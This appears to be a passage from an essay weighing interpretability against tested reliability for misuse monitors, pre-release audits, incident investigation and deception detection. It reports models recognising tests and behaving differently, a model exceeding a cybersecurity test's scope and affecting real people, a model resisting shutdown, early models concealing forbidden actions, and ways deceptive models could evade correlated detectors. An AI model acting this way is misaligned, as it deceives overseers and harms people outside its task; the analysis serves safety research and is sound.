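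Researchers could do something similar with AI. Suppose a probe detects lies in one model by picking up its representation of the true answer while it writes a false one. Before using the probe on a newer model, researchers could check whether that model also represents the true answer at the same point. They would need to know roughly what the probe reads, which is much less than Gao asks for but more than they could learn from the probe's score on the old model.

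The comparison with medicine has limits. Rats and humans inherited much of their biology from a common ancestor, while separate training runs may produce different mechanisms. A model can also recognise a test and behave better during it, which a patient's liver can't do in a clinical trial.

### Monitoring for misuse

Developers use monitors to catch people who try to misuse a model, for example to attack computer systems. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Preventing misuse of the public version therefore depends largely on its safeguards.

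Many failures of a monitor are easy to observe. Testers can send it prompts they know are harmful and count how many it misses, and staff can review its false alarms. Suppose 100 in every million prompts are harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag 95 harmful prompts and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its warnings will be correct. A company can discover this, and add a second check on flagged prompts, without knowing how the monitor works.

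Test conditions can also be close to real use, because the company can sample its own traffic. The match is never perfect, because attackers change their methods when a monitor stops them, and the company may never learn about misuse that the monitor missed. The company must also retest any monitor that reads activations for each new model, but it can repeat these tests often and cheaply.

For this use, a reliable tool is mostly enough, as long as the company keeps testing it. Understanding would help most with kinds of attack nobody has tried yet.

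### Audits before release

Before releasing a model widely, a developer audits it to find out how it will behave. A serious problem is that the model may notice it is being tested. Anthropic uses interpretability tools to estimate how often this happens. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviews each test transcript, and another model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence links awareness of being tested to a particular choice the model made.

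cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether evaluation awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Suppose the model misbehaves in 1% of transcripts, none of them among the 43% that show awareness of the test. Without that awareness, the rate would still be 1% if awareness made no difference to whether the model misbehaved, and 44% if it prevented misconduct in every one of those transcripts. The true figure is presumably much closer to 1%, but researchers can't narrow the range using only the share of transcripts that show awareness. They would have to know what the internal evidence represents and how it affects the model's choices.

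Some audit failures come to light later. In June 2026, Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 as "very low". By the time it released Mythos 5.1 in September, it had changed its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low", because disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one set of tests, in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

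The developer can therefore learn from its mistakes, but sometimes only after the model has affected someone. There is also no settled way to turn audit results into a rating. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk from Mythos 5.2 is still low, but says that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes such judgements by feel. Auditors need to understand at least partly how testing changes the model's behaviour, because otherwise a good result may reflect only how the model behaves in tests.

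### Finding the cause of a bad behaviour

After an incident, developers want to know why the model acted as it did. The answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" or which details of the situation influenced it. Lindsey gives the growing need for such investigations as one reason his team changed direction.

Investigators of an incident can often tell when their explanation is wrong. If they think a particular instruction caused the behaviour, they can change it and run the model again. Google DeepMind used this method to find that an ambiguous prompt had led Gemini to resist shutdown. Investigators who have the full transcript can closely recreate the conditions of the incident, though less closely if the model was dealing with real people or websites that have since changed.

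Reading a model's chain of thought is a good way to find possible causes, but it can miss some. Nanda described to Wiblin a study in which models compared two things, such as the atomic numbers of magnesium and aluminium, and then answered the same question with the order reversed. The models sometimes gave contradictory answers. In their reasoning, they recalled facts or chose arguments that supported each answer, and never mentioned the order.

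Anthropic has used evidence from a model's internals when the model's words were unclear. In a few incidents, early versions of Claude Mythos Preview tried to hide actions they weren't supposed to take. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active at the time, and concludes that the model was aware it was being deceptive. The system card for Mythos 5 says interpretability analyses indicate that the model knew it was crossing a line when it took reckless actions for a user's benefit.

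These conclusions depend on what the features mean. A feature labelled "concealment" might be active because the model is hiding something, or because it recognises that someone could see its action as concealment. Awareness of deception also doesn't show what caused the deception. Karvonen and colleagues got poor results when they used activation-reading tools to identify causes, so such readings are better treated as hypotheses to test.

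When the goal is to find what caused a model's behaviour, needing a reliable tool differs little from needing understanding, because a tool that reliably finds causes has to produce correct explanations. Those explanations don't have to be detailed. If clearer instructions stop the behaviour, a developer may not need to know which attention heads process them. To claim that the model intended to deceive someone, though, the developer needs a correct account of what was happening inside it.

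### Assurance that a model is not deceiving its overseers

Detecting deception is the hardest use for a track record to support. When a monitor misses a harmful prompt, the resulting harm may reveal the mistake, but a model that successfully deceives its overseers leaves them with the same evidence as an honest one. Amodei compares relying on a model's outward behaviour to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, which may be informative but is obviously unreliable.

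Researchers can test lie detectors on models they have trained to deceive, but the detectors may respond to something specific to that training. Natural examples of deception would be better, and Google DeepMind thinks it would be reasonable to postpone research on lie detection until there are more convincing ones.

Evidence from older models is also becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A method that catches deception by reading a model's chain of thought could have an excellent record on older models but miss more deception in newer ones.

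Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues for this kind of assurance. It claims that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and supports this with four claims, which concern experience with earlier Anthropic models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, how Anthropic trained the particular models, and the results of its alignment assessment.

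The appeal to earlier models is a clear case of extrapolation. Anthropic acknowledges that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may be aware of being tested more often than Anthropic believes. The claim about training depends less on new models resembling earlier ones, but it requires some understanding of how training produces misalignment.

Combining safeguards helps only if they don't all fail together. Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of deceptive models. If their failures are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if half of each detector's misses share a cause, such as models behaving differently whenever they recognise a test, all three will miss at least 5%, 50 times as many. Developers can't measure this overlap directly when the models they most need to count are those every detector missed.

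They can estimate it only if they know something about why each detector works. A detector that reads the chain of thought and one that reads activations may seem independent, but both could depend on the model putting its plan into words. Researchers could test this without explaining the whole model, by checking whether both detectors still work when the model solves a problem without writing out its reasoning.
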